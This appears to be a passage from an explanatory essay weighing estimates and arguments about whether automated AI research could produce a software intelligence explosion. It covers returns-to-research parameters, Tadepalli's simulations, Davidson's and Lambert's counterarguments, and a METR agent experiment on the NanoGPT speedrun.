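Eth and Davidson's estimates run from 1 to 4, so they expect the condition to hold once automation is complete. Tadepalli compares these estimates with others. Estimates for language models and computer vision have central values between 1.2 and 1.9, though their ranges are wide, and one for computer chess is 0.83.

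Cunningham and colleagues also include r in their calibration, but they set it to 1, the bottom of Eth and Davidson's range. An r of 4 would reduce the 15% threshold to about 4%, and even with the estimated productivity gain of 9% per point, any r above about 1.8 would make the acceleration self-sustaining. Most of the apparent conflict between the two analyses comes from their different values of r.

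Tadepalli's own estimate of r is 1.07. The computing power needed to run a model at a fixed level of performance has been falling by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while the staff of the leading laboratories has grown by a factor of about 2.4, and r is the logarithm of the first factor divided by the logarithm of the second. Given the uncertainty, r could be anywhere from 0.45 to 2.52. To estimate how fast AI takes over research tasks, he used METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, and found that this side of the condition is met by a wider margin. Both sides held in 49% of 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs.

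He warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, since it reflects the ranges he chose. The outcome's dependence on efficiency growth is more informative. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. His model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so it tests whether AI labour could replace human labour, but not whether AI researchers would have enough chips to try their ideas.

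Davidson (2026) has since considered part of that gap in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* If many past innovations pay off only in large training runs, then some measured progress in software came from larger runs and would disappear on a fixed stock of chips. Davidson agrees that this weakens the case for such an explosion, but guesses that the effect is small because he thinks AI companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and training runs don't grow enough in that time to distort the result much. He asks companies to publish the data, but for now his conclusion depends on a guess about their internal methods.

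### Lambert's case for friction

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects AI to become central to AI research without causing a take-off. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects in March 2026, he predicts that progress will look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight. He accepts that models already help to improve models, but argues that the loop loses efficiency as it runs.

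One loss comes from the kind of research AI can automate. Agents are good at improving a single score, such as a model's error on a test set, but the best researchers make many ideas work together in one system. Lambert reports that most of the difficulty in the later stages of training comes from gaining the last 1 to 3% of performance, especially without damaging the model's other abilities. He also recalls that people were excited about AutoML, software that searched for better model designs, when he was a doctoral student, but it never changed his job.

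Cunningham and colleagues allow for something similar. They distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that are useful in the wider economy, and their condition depends only on the narrow ones. Algorithmic efficiency could therefore accelerate while models improved much more slowly at everything else. Lambert could then be right about the models people use even though he was wrong about the loop.

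His other main argument is that each additional agent contributes less. A researcher can get a lot out of three or four agents, but few people can organize 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. The agents are also copies of similar models, so they tend to try the same things. In growth models, the parameter λ represents this duplication. If λ is 1, doubling the research effort doubles the rate of discovery. If λ is 0.5, 10,000 agents discover things only 100 times as fast as one.

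An experiment by METR, described by Cunningham and colleagues, supports Lambert on this point. It tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, where human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1% improvement. The agents' first improvements cost less, but after a few thousand dollars' worth of work, more spending produced almost no further improvement. The experiment covered only one kind of agent on one heavily studied problem, and a new model may find improvements its predecessor could not. Whether the loop can sustain itself depends on whether new models bring new ideas faster than the old ideas run out.

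Lambert adds that people will go on deciding which projects get a company's computers, but he considers this a minor source of friction.

Lambert's forecast is hard to test because whether progress looks linear depends on the scale. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 6.5 × ln(3) ≈ 7 points a year, so steady exponential progress in efficiency would look linear on the index. METR found that Anthropic's line became steeper after October 2025, which counts against a single straight line. But a line that bends once, when coding agents arrive, and then stays straight would still fit Lambert's forecast. Cotra's extrapolation requires the line to keep getting steeper, and a year of data is too little to distinguish the two.
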